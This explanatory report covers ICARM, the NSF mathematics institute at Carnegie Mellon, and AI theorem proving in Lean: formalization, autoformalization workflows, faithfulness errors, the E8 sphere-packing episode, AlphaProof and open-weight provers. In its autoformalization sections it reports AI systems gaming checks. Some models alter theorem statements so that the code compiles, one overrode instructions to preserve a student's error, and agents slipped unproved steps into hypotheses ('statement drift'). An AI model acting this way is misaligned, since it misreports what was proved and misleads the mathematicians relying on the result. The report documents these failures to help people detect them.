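# ICARM's aims for AI-assisted mathematics and machine theorem proving

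## What is ICARM, and what does it want from AI in mathematics?

The Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics (ICARM) is a national research institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It helps mathematicians use computer programs that check proofs, search for proofs, or learn patterns from mathematical data. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds the institute, and Jeremy Avigad, a professor of mathematics and philosophy at the university, directs it.

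According to ICARM, the institute was conceived in 2023 in response to a workshop and report of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine called *Artificial Intelligence to Assist Mathematical Reasoning*. Its funding became public on 4 August 2025, and it began work on 1 September as a three-year pilot. NSF expects to provide $6.6 million up to 31 August 2028 and had committed $4.1 million of that by June 2026, according to the record of award 2425401, *Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics*. The Simons Foundation, a private funder of science and mathematics, gives additional support, according to Carnegie Mellon University's launch announcement, *New NSF Institute at CMU Will Help Mathematicians Harness AI*. Avigad (2026) recalls in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that NSF was cutting the budgets of all the sister institutes when ICARM began.

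ICARM is one of seven mathematics institutes that NSF currently supports. In August 2025 NSF announced over $74 million for six institutes, and Carnegie Mellon accordingly called ICARM one of six. NSF's current list also includes the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) at the University of California, Los Angeles, which has NSF support until 2030 (IPAM, 2025), and ICARM now describes itself as one of seven. IPAM was probably left off the first list because the Trump administration was withholding NSF grants from the university that summer, until a federal judge ordered it to restore them, as Fortune (2025) reported in mid-August.

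Johndrow's 2026 article for Carnegie Mellon, *From Proof to Program*, expands ICARM as "Institute for Computation and AI for Research in Mathematics". This looks like a mistake rather than a new name, since ICARM itself, the award record and NSF's current list all still use "Computer-Aided Reasoning".

It is unclear what happens after the pilot, but more money might come from the Simons Foundation. In October 2026 the foundation launched a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with AI (Simons Foundation, 2026). Its partners are OpenAI and Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), and much of its purpose is to pay for expert assessment of AI-produced results. ICARM is not among the named partners. Four days after the launch, the foundation published a call for applications, *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes*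 (2026), with a deadline of 1 December. ICARM seems an obvious candidate, but there is no public sign of whether it applied.

### Three technologies

ICARM has "reasoning" in its name, where an older institute might have had "computation". Computers have done numerical and algebraic calculation for mathematicians for decades. ICARM's *Resources* page lists three newer technologies that go beyond calculation: formalization with proof assistants, symbolic AI, and machine learning.

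**Formalization.** Mathematicians normally publish informal proofs, written in prose and formulas, which skip whatever an expert reader can fill in. A formal proof skips nothing. The mathematician Thomas Hales defines it as a proof that has passed an exhaustive check at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). There are far too many steps for a person to check by hand, so people use a proof assistant, a program in which they write definitions, statements and proofs for the computer to verify. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

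```lean
theorem sum_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line is the statement. It names the theorem, introduces two arbitrary natural numbers `a` and `b`, and states that adding them in either order gives the same result. The second line is the proof, which only cites the commutativity of addition, a fact already in Lean's library. If the author had cited the matching fact about multiplication, `Nat.mul_comm a b`, Lean would have rejected the proof, because that fact is true but does not establish the claim.

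A proof in Lean counts only if the kernel, a small program inside Lean, accepts it, regardless of the proof's length or whether a professor or a language model wrote it. This matters a great deal once machines start writing proofs, because anyone who wants to rely on a result has to trust the kernel and read the statement, but can ignore the author's reputation.

Large formal proofs are feasible because authors can build on Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Hales counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in it, from more than 700 contributors. ICARM's director, Avigad, was reportedly Lean's first user. Mario Carneiro, one of Avigad's graduate students, began Mathlib with Johannes Hölzl in 2017. One large formal proof, of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines.

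**Symbolic AI.** Symbolic methods reason by explicit logical rules. A typical tool is the SAT solver, which takes a list of constraints on true-or-false variables and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that no such values exist. A toy problem gives the flavour. Try to colour the numbers 1 to 5 red or blue so that no sum x + y = z has all three of its numbers in the same colour, where x and y may be equal. For a solver, each number becomes one variable (true for red, false for blue), and each sum becomes two constraints: not all red, not all blue. The deduction then runs as follows:

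- Suppose 1 is red. Because 1 + 1 = 2, the number 2 must be blue.
- Because 2 + 2 = 4, the number 4 must be red.
- Because 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 4 = 5, both 3 and 5 must be blue.
- But 2 + 3 = 5, and now all three of those are blue.

Starting with 1 in blue fails in the same way with the colours swapped, so no colouring works, and this chain of deductions is a proof. The same question with five colours stayed open for about a century. Marijn Heule, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who is now part of ICARM's leadership, settled it in 2017 by showing that five colours are enough for the numbers from 1 to 160 but not for 1 to 161. The proof filled two petabytes, which is too long for a person to read, but a formally verified program checked it.

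**Machine learning** systems learn a model from data instead of following rules that someone wrote down. In 2021, researchers at DeepMind worked with the mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby on knots. They trained a neural network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from geometric measurements. The network predicted well, which suggested that the signature and the measurements were related. The mathematicians used the measurements that mattered most to the prediction to guess a formula, corrected it, and proved the corrected version in the ordinary way, without the network.

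In neural theorem proving, a neural network, usually a large language model, tries to write the proof itself. Language models are flexible, but they can produce fluent arguments that are wrong. Sean Welleck, who studies such models at Carnegie Mellon and helps lead ICARM, tells Johndrow that this is their key limitation and that Lean supplies the missing check. In formal systems, the model writes Lean code, Lean checks it, and the system can try again if the check fails. Symbolic tools can take over parts of the search. Other systems write only informal proofs, which somebody still has to read. ICARM includes both kinds in its account of the field and does not insist that every proof be checked in Lean.

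### What the institute wants, and what it does about it

ICARM's mission has three parts. It aims to help mathematicians use the new technologies while keeping mathematics central to everything it does. It also aims to unite mathematicians of all kinds with computer scientists, students and other researchers. Finally, it wants both mathematics and the technologies to be accessible to everyone.

To empower mathematicians, ICARM employs technical staff, whom it calls innovation engineers, to help researchers use the tools. Its *Collaborative Visits* programme brings teams of two to six researchers to Pittsburgh for one to four weeks and gives them office space, computing and access to the engineers. Applicants choose their own project, from any area of the mathematical sciences, but have to explain why proof assistants, automated reasoning or machine learning are central to it. Reviewers consider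 both the project's mathematical significance and the role of the tools. In practice, "keeping mathematics central" roughly means that mathematicians choose the question and have to justify using the software to answer it.

ICARM tries to unite the disciplines mostly through its *Workshops*. These usually last five days, and proposals list 20 to 30 possible participants. Organisers must write a report on the state of the subject afterwards, but they need not produce a theorem or software. The first workshop, "Lean for PDEs", took place in October 2025 with the Simons Laufer Mathematical Sciences Institute in Berkeley. Partial differential equations (PDEs) describe things like heat and fluid flow, and the participants spent a week expressing their theory in Lean. Some were experts on the equations and others on formalization. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a number theorist and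 longtime Lean user, took part remotely. According to *The NSF Mathematics Institutes* (Roberts, 2026), Buzzard pointed out that neither he nor a PDE specialist could have written the code alone. Number theorists and PDE specialists normally have little reason to work together, so this is decent evidence for the second aim, though it comes from only one participant at one event.

One way ICARM provides access is through its *Summer Schools*, which give graduate students and recent PhDs two weeks of training, usually with projects in the second week. The institute pays for travel and housing. It also has a public discussion forum that anyone can read. The mathematician Matthew Ballard announced the forum's opening on 18 February 2026 in a Lean community chat thread (Ballard (2025), in *Discussion*). Its first big topic was First Proof, a set of research problems that mathematicians had posed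 to AI systems.

The newest project is a registry called Palomar, which ICARM incubated with the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. Tao (2026) explains in *Palomar* that the registry is needed because many AI-generated proofs now come with Lean code, and people who do not know Lean struggle to tell what the code proves. They would have to confirm that the proof passes Lean's checks, that it uses no extra axioms, and that the formal statement matches the claim in English. Lean's kernel cannot check the last of these because it has no access to what the author meant.

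An entry in Palomar therefore has a short, readable file with the formal statement, a proof of any length, and a description in plain language. A program called Comparator checks that the proof establishes exactly the statement in the short file. A large language model then judges whether the description appears to match, which is a much weaker check. Terence Tao, who sits on Palomar's scientific advisory board with Avigad, stresses that Palomar is not a peer-reviewed journal and does not judge whether a result is new or interesting. Palomar still makes the one thing a human has to read much shorter.

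ICARM supports the people who use the tools by offering staff time, computing, training, meetings and shared infrastructure. It is not competing to build a prover, and none of the programmes above involves training a model to beat other models. Heule and Welleck do research on automated reasoning and language models in their own academic work, and visitors may well produce software or benchmarks. ICARM's role in the First Proof discussion was to host, so Ballard withheld judgement on whether one entrant had formalized a problem's statement accurately.

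Descriptions of ICARM emphasize different aims. The abstract in NSF's award record describes harnessing a revolution in AI to accelerate progress in mathematics. Carnegie Mellon University promises faster and more reliable reasoning for cybersecurity, finance, space and health care. ICARM's mission statement does not mention speed, and its first point includes the condition that mathematics stay central. These aims are compatible up to a point, but a system that produced many correct theorems nobody understood would arguably satisfy the aim in the NSF abstract and not those in ICARM's mission statement.

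### The director's reasons

In essays written in a personal capacity, Avigad gives his view of why mathematics needs to be kept central. The essays go well beyond any policy the institute has adopted.

*Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (Avigad, 2025), which appeared six months before the announcement of ICARM, starts from the worry that neural networks may make mathematical abstraction unnecessary. Logic and explicit rules dominated AI from its beginnings in the 1950s until the end of the century. Then neural networks, which learn from data, overtook rule-based systems in one field after another. Abstraction may only ever have been a way for creatures with limited minds to simplify the world enough to think about it, whereas a network may be able to handle the full complexity directly. Avigad does not think mathematicians can answer this worry by saying that their subject is beautiful, because beauty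 does not win over people who dislike mathematics and hardly justifies making every child study it.

The reply uses the example of a town whose council wants a new bridge. The mayor asks ChatGPT for a design and gets instructions and pretty pictures, but no mathematics. But the builders need exact lengths, angles and tolerances, and the mayor has to say how much traffic the bridge must carry and how long it must last, so mathematics is needed to *specify* what people want. It is also needed to *check* what they get, because a collapse would be a disaster and engineers should see the calculations and go over them independently.

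Avigad thinks this defence is too weak, because it leaves the machine at the centre, with all the answers, and reduces mathematics to a language for telling it what people want and checking what it produces. The harder problem is that the townspeople do not yet know what they want. They have to *deliberate* together about whether the bridge should have footpaths, which residents gain and which lose, and how to weigh traffic against the river. They do this with costs, projections, probabilities and causes, which are all mathematical ideas. They can keep reasoning this way and use AI to do it better, or they can skip the mathematics and accept what the system tells them, as they would an oracle. Avigad regards the second as giving up something essential to being human.

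Improvements in AI affect the three parts of the argument differently. Avigad wants the calculations audited "until AI has established a track record", which implies that the case for checking weakens as the systems become more reliable. The case for deliberation does not weaken, because even a perfect bridge designer cannot decide for the residents what they care about. But the mathematics that a town council uses to deliberate is fairly elementary. The example is a strong argument for widespread mathematical education and for models that people can inspect, but a much less direct one for paying specialists to prove new theorems in pure mathematics. That conclusion needs another premise, for instance that today's research will produce the useful concepts of the future.

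That gap matters more in the second essay, from March 2026, which is about the mathematics profession. By then AI systems had solved some of the First Proof problems and completed a formal proof about sphere packing in eight dimensions. Avigad concludes that "AI will soon be able to prove theorems better than we can." He then asks why universities employ mathematicians at all. One reason is that some students enjoy the subject enough to major in it, but they may stop enjoying it if doing mathematics comes to mean querying a machine. Avigad takes little comfort in the reply, which colleagues often make, that chess engines did not end professional chess, since schools do not make children play chess for thirteen years and few people can make a living teaching it. The other reason is that mathematicians teach courses for engineers, business students and computer scientists. If those students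 can hand their exercises to AI, and will do the same in their jobs, their departments may stop asking for the courses.

Avigad, who heads an institute that exists to spread these technologies, admits in the essay, "I may be complicit in the disruption". Avigad argues in defence that AI has arrived whether mathematicians like it or not, and that they will all be complicit if they fail to respond. Avigad recommends that mathematicians "own" the technology by taking an active part in deploying it and shaping it to their purposes, and by teaching students to use it without losing the core intuitions of the subject. Designing benchmarks for AI companies is not enough, in Avigad's view. The essay also asks whether it would be so bad if AI helped to settle Goldbach's conjecture or P versus NP. A further essay, Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, was again optimistic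 in August.

ICARM says in its mission statement that mathematics is more important than ever in the age of AI, because it lets people pose precise queries, write exact specifications and demand justifications they can audit. This is close to the argument of the 2025 essay. The mission statement does not include Avigad's forecast that machines will surpass people at proving theorems, his admission of complicity or his fears about jobs, which are his alone.

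As a plan, "own it" is less developed than the diagnosis before it. Companies build the strongest provers and decide what to use them for, and $6.6 million over three years will not change that. Mathematicians can realistically own only the libraries, the standards for what counts as a verified result, the choice of questions, and the training of the next generation, which are the things ICARM's programmes target. Whether that is enough to keep mathematicians in charge depends a good deal on how well machines already translate and prove mathematics without them.

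## How does AI turn ordinary mathematics into proofs a computer can check?

In autoformalization, an AI system translates informal mathematics into a proof assistant's language. The work divides into two tasks. The system has to translate the statement of a theorem, and it has to supply a formal proof, either by translating the author's argument or by finding another one. Take the sentence "the sum of two even integers is even". A system might translate the statement like this:

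```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : Int) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Replacing it with `exact ha.add hb`, which cites a fact in Mathlib, completes the theorem. Lean can check that proof, but no program can guarantee that the Lean statement means the same as the English sentence. Most of the trouble with autoformalization comes from this limitation.

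### From a paper to a Lean project

LeanFlow, a system from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), starts from a whole mathematical paper. Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues (2026), in *LeanFlow*, describe a workflow that runs roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary software, with no language model involved, finds the paper's main file and extracts its theorems, proofs, labels and references.
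2. A language model writes a blueprint. In formalization, a blueprint is a detailed informal plan with a graph of which results depend on which. LeanFlow's version also links each passage of the paper to the Lean definition or theorem that will represent it.
3. The model drafts the definitions and statements in Lean, with `sorry` in place of every proof, and Lean confirms that the draft compiles.
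4. A fresh session of a language model compares each statement with the paper. It looks for altered hypotheses, a weaker conclusion, variables of the wrong type, or "for all" and "there exists" in the wrong order. If it finds a problem, the statement goes back for redrafting before any work on the proof.
5. A control program hands the model one theorem at a time. The model can write the proof and add auxiliary lemmas, but it cannot touch the statement.
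6. Lean checks each attempt. If the model tries to prove x + y = y + x with `rfl`, which works only when both sides compute to the same thing, it gets back the unproved goal and an error message at that line. It then repairs the proof. The control program records failed attempts so that the model does not repeat them.
7. Lean builds the whole project, the kernel checks every proof, and a scan looks for leftover placeholders and unapproved axioms.

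Milikić and colleagues tested this on two short papers, one about Pythagorean triples and one about probability measures. With Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, LeanFlow finished both papers, but without the one-theorem-at-a-time queue it finished neither within 2,000 calls to the model. With the stronger GPT-5.5, every variant finished both. The workflow seems to matter less for completing proofs as models improve, but the evidence is limited to two papers with one run per variant.

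The review in step 4 is meant to catch code that compiles but doesn't faithfully represent the paper's mathematics. When the researchers skipped the blueprint and the review for the paper on Pythagorean triples, the model represented the paper's polynomials only as functions on the integers. The code compiled, but its version of the theorem was less faithful to the original.

### What the kernel cannot check

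Because the kernel has no access to the paper, a mistranslated theorem with a valid proof passes.

Subtraction gives a simple example. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting one from another has to produce a natural number. Where the ordinary answer would be negative, Lean gives 0:

```lean
example : (2 - 5 : Nat) = 0 := rfl
```

Suppose a paper uses the identity (a − b) + b = a, which holds for all integers, and a model translates it into Lean with a and b as natural numbers. The Lean version is false because Lean computes 2 − 5 as 0 in the natural numbers, so for a = 2 and b = 5 the left side is 5 and the right side is 2. This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove the false statement and the failure may prompt someone to look at it. It is worse when the translation turns a false statement into a true one. For example, "the difference a − b is never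 negative" is false for integers but true for Lean's natural numbers, so the kernel will accept a proof of it.

Mathlib has a similar convention for matrices, where the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse is the zero matrix. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that a model made because of this convention. In the source, a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity if it is closed under products and inverses. The model left out the unstated condition that the matrices are invertible. The set containing only the zero matrix then satisfies every hypothesis but does not contain the identity.

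Swapping two quantifiers can make a theorem trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function f on a nonempty compact set attains its maximum, which means there is a point x in the set with f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. With the quantifiers swapped, the theorem says only that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is always true because x can equal y.

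A theorem can also be provable because its hypotheses contradict each other:

```lean
theorem nonsense (n : Nat) (h1 : n < 3) (h2 : 5 < n) : n = n + 1 := by
  omega
```

If a theorem assumes that a number n is both below 3 and above 5, `omega`, Lean's routine for integer arithmetic, can prove that n equals n + 1, because anything follows from a contradiction. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the theorem applies to no actual number.

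In real translations the contradiction can be much harder to spot. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) had AI agents translate a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. One entry describes the zeros of the Fresnel integral in order of absolute value. The Lean version assumed that the real parts of the zeros keep increasing, which is impossible because some zeros far along the list have real parts arbitrarily close to 0. The proof compiled, and every language-model judge in the comparison approved the translation. A mechanical test caught the contradiction. It replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the hypotheses are probably contradictory.

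### How often translations go wrong

Zhang and colleagues had several systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into code. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models each graded its faithfulness at 9 or 10 out of 10. An agent built on GPT-5.2, with search tools and access to Lean, produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed both checks. Human reviewers then checked every translation that compiled but failed the faithfulness grading. For about four-fifths of these, a majority of the reviewers confirmed that the error was real.

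Compiler feedback caused much of this gap. Giving GPT-5.2 access to Lean's error messages, with no other tools, raised the number of accepted translations from 45 to 127. It also raised the number that compiled but were not accepted from 9 to 76, probably because a model can remove an error message by changing what the theorem claims. *LeanSide* (2026) describes this happening in a system that translates students' proofs. Experts judged 2% of the translations unfaithful when the student's step was correct and 18% when it was wrong. In a typical case, a student had left out a matrix transpose, the Lean version would not compile with the mistake, and the system corrected it despite instructions to preserve it.

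Newer models do far better. With one attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced code that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the textbook statements. GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83% for each. Other models reviewed the 54 rejections more closely and attributed only 4 to mistranslation and most of the rest to the judge. The true error rate could be higher because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and Claude Opus 5.5 did part of the reviewing, including of its own work. Even so, mistranslation of textbook statements is probably now uncommon.

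Research mathematics is harder. On 145 statements from one research-level Lean project, LeanFlow with GPT-5.5 proved its own translation in 81.2% of cases, but only 75.7% of the translations matched the human-written versions. The matching test is a search for a proof that two statements are equivalent. It can miss some equivalent pairs, so the figures do not give an exact error rate, but they do show that counting completed proofs overstates success.

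Mei and Douglas tried to improve on language-model judges by adding the placeholder test and a numerical test, which plugs sample values into both sides of a formula. On a set of formulas that included many deliberate errors, 15.7% of the translations that GPT-5.5 approved were wrong. With the full set of checks, the figure fell to 4.8%, but the stricter method also wrongly flagged 45% of the correct translations. The numerical test also caught a statement that was false in the original and that a model had translated faithfully.

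### What people still do

For long proofs, people still have to decide whether the formal theorem is the right one. In _Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE_, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents formalize a hundred-page proof from quantum complexity theory. The agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days.

At the end of April, 114 of the project's 283 planned definitions and theorems were incomplete, although only the main theorem still contained an explicit `sorry`. Agents had often added a hard step to a lemma's hypotheses instead of proving it, so the lemma compiled but the step still had to be proved elsewhere. Lu and colleagues call such changes statement drift. When the agents restored the intended statements, the number of `sorry` placeholders rose from one to ten before it fell to zero. Some developers now warn their agents about this,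 as in the line "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem" from the instructions in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026).

The human supervisors set objectives and decided what to do when the formalization and the paper disagreed. At the end, they audited the main theorem and every definition it relied on, with help from an author of the original proof. The work revealed two faulty conditions in the published theorem and several incorrect error bounds in the paper, all of which the team could repair.

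Human review is also imperfect. Three reviewers scored the matrix translation described above at 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, and people wrote many of the faulty statements in the miniF2F benchmark. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports that 16 of those statements are unprovable as written. But reviewers need to read only the final statement and the definitions it depends on, because a badly stated intermediate lemma cannot make a false final theorem provable, though it can waste months of work.

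A theorem may add nothing new to mathematics even if its proof has been checked and its statement is faithful to the source. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey from the University of California, Los Angeles, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) assess proof correctness, faithfulness and novelty separately. Assessing faithfulness involves comparing the statement with its source, while assessing novelty requires searching the literature and consulting experts. They also recommend recording the computing resources used, whether others can reproduce the work, and what people contributed. People's contributions became a contentious subject in the sphere-packing project.

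### The sphere-packing project

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that an arrangement called the E8 lattice is the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions. Early in 2024 Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, an undergraduate on exchange at EPFL, began to formalize the proof, according to the maintainers in the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*. Viazovska wrote the first blueprint. Several other researchers joined, and the team made its code public in June 2025.

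That autumn a startup called Math, Inc. told the team that its autoformalization agent, Gauss, had filled 30 of the project's `sorry` placeholders. The company contributed some of this code and then stopped communicating, and the team assumed it had lost interest. On 30 January 2026 its chief executive, Jesse Han, met Hariharan in Pittsburgh and asked for help with the 24-dimensional case. Hariharan suggested finishing the eight-dimensional case first, and Han replied that Gauss had already finished it.

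Gauss took five days to do work that the team had expected to take another six months, according to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026). It then completed the 24-dimensional case in two weeks. The company writes that Gauss had only the original paper as input. This slightly overstates the achievement, since Avigad points out that the 24-dimensional proof builds on the eight-dimensional one.

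The published line counts differ. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that Gauss took the project from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, and that a clean-up reduced this to 60,000. Math, Inc. reports growth from 70,000 lines to about 200,000, probably because it counted from the point where the eight-dimensional proof was done. The team's paper dates the verification to February, presumably because checking the code took until then.

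The team made sure that Gauss had not altered any definitions, that the code used only Lean's standard axioms, and that it contained no obvious tricks to make Lean accept an invalid proof. David Renshaw, ICARM's first innovation engineer, ran further tests. People had written the definitions and the main statement before Gauss finished the proof, so the risk of mistranslation in the eight-dimensional case was small.

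The complaint was about how the company, Math, Inc., had behaved. Avigad endorses Matthew Ballard's description of the episode as a "drive-by proving". The team, mostly early-career researchers, had spent almost two years on the plan and the groundwork, and a press release could easily have presented the result as a triumph of AI alone. They worried even more that the company would declare the project finished, leaving little incentive to turn the code into something useful. Math, Inc. eventually agreed to a joint announcement, gave the team credit, and promised to work with them publicly to revise the code.

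Hariharan and colleagues describe much that needed revision, including proofs hundreds of lines long, repeated patterns that a person would have turned into reusable lemmas, and separate proofs of trivialities such as 4 = 2 + 2. Cutting the proof from 80,000 lines to 60,000 was harder than generating it. In April the team was still working out how closely Gauss had followed the intended argument.

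The dispute exposed a disagreement about what formalization is for. If the goal is a certificate of correctness, the project was complete in January. Avigad considers that certificate "close to worthless" on its own, because nobody doubted Viazovska's theorem. The participants wanted to understand the mathematics better and to build a library that others could use. Math, Inc. does not dispute the second aim. The company concedes in its announcement that a compiling proof "is not the end of the story", and it cut its code from a peak of 500,000 lines before releasing it. But it pursued the certificate first, without telling the people who would have to maintain the result.

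Avigad's verdict is right for sphere packing but does not apply to every theorem. Lu and colleagues formalized a proof that replaced an earlier argument whose gap had affected several published results, so a certificate was worth having for its own sake. Thomas Vidick has since built a complete formal proof of MIP* = RE on top of their code. AI-written code can evidently serve as a library, at least when people supervise its structure along the way. Revising Gauss's sphere packing code may make it usable as a library too, but it is less clear that revision can give the participants the understanding they had hoped to gain by working out the proof themselves.

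## How do AI theorem provers work, and what do their benchmark scores show?

In nearly all AI theorem provers, a model generates part or all of a proof, Lean checks it, and the result determines what the model generates next.

Some provers propose one step at a time. A step in Lean is a tactic, a command that either closes the current goal or turns it into other goals. This short proof uses three tactics to show that if P and Q both hold, then so do Q and P:

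```lean
example (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The prover starts with one hypothesis, `h : P ∧ Q`, and one goal, `Q ∧ P`. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal into Q and P. The second half of the hypothesis, `h.2`, then proves Q. If the model had proposed `exact h.1` for Q, Lean would have returned an error, because `h.1` proves P, and the prover would have tried another tactic from the same point.

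Other provers write a whole proof and submit it to Lean. If it fails, they either start over or use Lean's error messages to repair it. Jiang and colleagues regard whole-proof and step-by-step generation as design choices, since whole-proof systems have not simply replaced step-by-step ones.

Developers also use Lean's verdicts to train models. They can train a model on its own accepted proofs without paying anyone to check them. The improved model then proves harder theorems, and those proofs become the next round of training data. Researchers call this expert iteration. Reinforcement learning uses the verdict directly as a reward.

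### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof ran this loop with an enormous amount of computing. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network with 3 billion parameters that reads the current hypotheses and goals. The network suggests promising tactics and estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. A tree search tries the tactics in Lean and spends most of its effort on the branches that look closest to a proof. The design comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go.

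A tactic, unlike a chess move, can split a goal into several that must all be proved. AlphaProof loses one point per tactic, but for a split goal only the longest branch counts. Suppose one split leaves parts that need 2 and 8 tactics, and another leaves parts that need 5 and 5. Both total 10, but the even split scores better because its longest branch is 5 instead of 8. This scoring favors dividing a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

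AlphaProof's network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Mathlib proofs. Reinforcement learning required far more theorems than people had ever formalized. A chess program can generate endless games from one starting position, but a prover has no equivalent source of problems, so DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslations did little harm because AlphaProof could still learn from proving or disproving the resulting statements. The reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's TPU AI chips for 20 days.

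If an ordinary search fails, AlphaProof can keep learning while it works on the problem by generating many variants of the theorem, such as special cases and generalizations, and running the same reinforcement learning on them. For a question about every function satisfying some equation, a variant might add the assumption that the function is continuous. On Putnam problems that DeepMind had kept out of training, AlphaProof solved 27.9% with two minutes of one chip's time per problem and 39.4% with twelve hours. Training on variants raised the score to 56.1%, about twice the two-minute result, but took an average of 500 chip-days per problem, or 360,000 times as much computing.

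AlphaProof became famous for its result at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which Google DeepMind (2024) announced that July. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of these asked for an answer as well as a proof, so a general language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. It then proved three of the five problems, including the competition's hardest, but solved neither combinatorics problem. It spent two to three days on each problem it proved, while human contestants get nine hours for all six. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

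At the 2025 Olympiad, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores by writing informal proofs, without experts translating the problems into formal language. *ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system, AlphaProof Nexus, applies agents guided by Lean's compiler to research problems. AlphaProof's training method has stayed relevant longer than its records, but Hubert and colleagues concede that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups.

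### Provers that anyone can download

Academic groups can instead use open-weight provers, whose trained parameters are free to download. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from 2025, breaks a theorem into subgoals. A model first writes a sketch with gaps:

```lean
theorem two_mul_le (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h2 : (a - b) ^ 2 = a ^ 2 - 2 * a * b + b ^ 2 := by sorry
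  linarith
```

Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the two intermediate claims before anyone has proved either. The prover then works on each `sorry` separately. Here `exact sq_nonneg (a - b)` replaces the first and `ring` replaces the second. DeepSeek first trained the model on proofs assembled this way, then used reinforcement learning.

Goedel-Prover-V2, also from 2025, learned from increasingly difficult synthetic problems that were slightly beyond what it could already prove. It also learned to repair its own failed proofs.

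The strongest open release of 2026 appears to be Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), which came out on 2 July. Mistral trained it in two settings. In one, the model submits a proof or disproof, reads the compiler's response and tries again. In the other, it edits files, runs commands and inspects goals across a whole Lean project. Leanstral 1.5 solved 587 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, for about $4 each. Mistral estimates that ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5, which solved 580, needed $300 or more per problem.

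Open weights matter for ICARM's aim of making the technology accessible to everyone. A university group can run an open-weight model without a company's permission, train it further on Lean code from its own field, and keep the exact version it used so that others can repeat the experiment. It can't do this with Aleph Prover, which leads on PutnamBench but is not publicly available. Running an open-weight model can still require expensive hardware. Leanstral uses only about 6.5 billion of its 119 billion parameters for each token, which reduces computation, but all of them have to be in memory. At two bytes per parameter, that takes nearly 240 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary workstation has. Mistral also offers free access to Leanstral over the internet, but a group that relies on this can't control which version it uses.

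Open weights alone are not enough to rebuild a model. Kripner and Straka (2026) point out in *NanoProof* that the stronger open-weight provers come without their training data or the software pipeline that produced them. They released both for their own small prover, along with its weights. It solves 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems in 16 attempts, well behind the leaders, but training it took less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing. It may be more useful than a stronger model to a student learning how provers work.

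### Do provers need special training?

A general language model can also prove theorems if software lets it run Lean, search Mathlib and revise its work. In *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?*, Nabi, Vogl and Nabi (2026) compared this approach with special training. Goedel-Prover-V2 comes in two sizes, each made by training a general Qwen3 model on Lean proofs, so they could compare each model before and after that training. Each model had up to 32 chances to write and repair a proof. The Lean training added 33 to 38 percentage points on miniF2F, and the small specialized model easily beat a general one four times its size. Giving the models relevant theorems from Mathlib or a map of related results never added more than 3 points.

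Special training seems much less necessary for the largest models. Around December 2025, the best set-up in G-Research's *The Three Horsemen*, a test of general coding agents, proved 213 PutnamBench problems. By September 2026, a system built on the general model DeepSeek V4 had proved all 672, according to leaderboard figures in *Numina Fuse* (2026). Better models probably explain much of the improvement, but the software around the model and the amount spent on each problem matter too.

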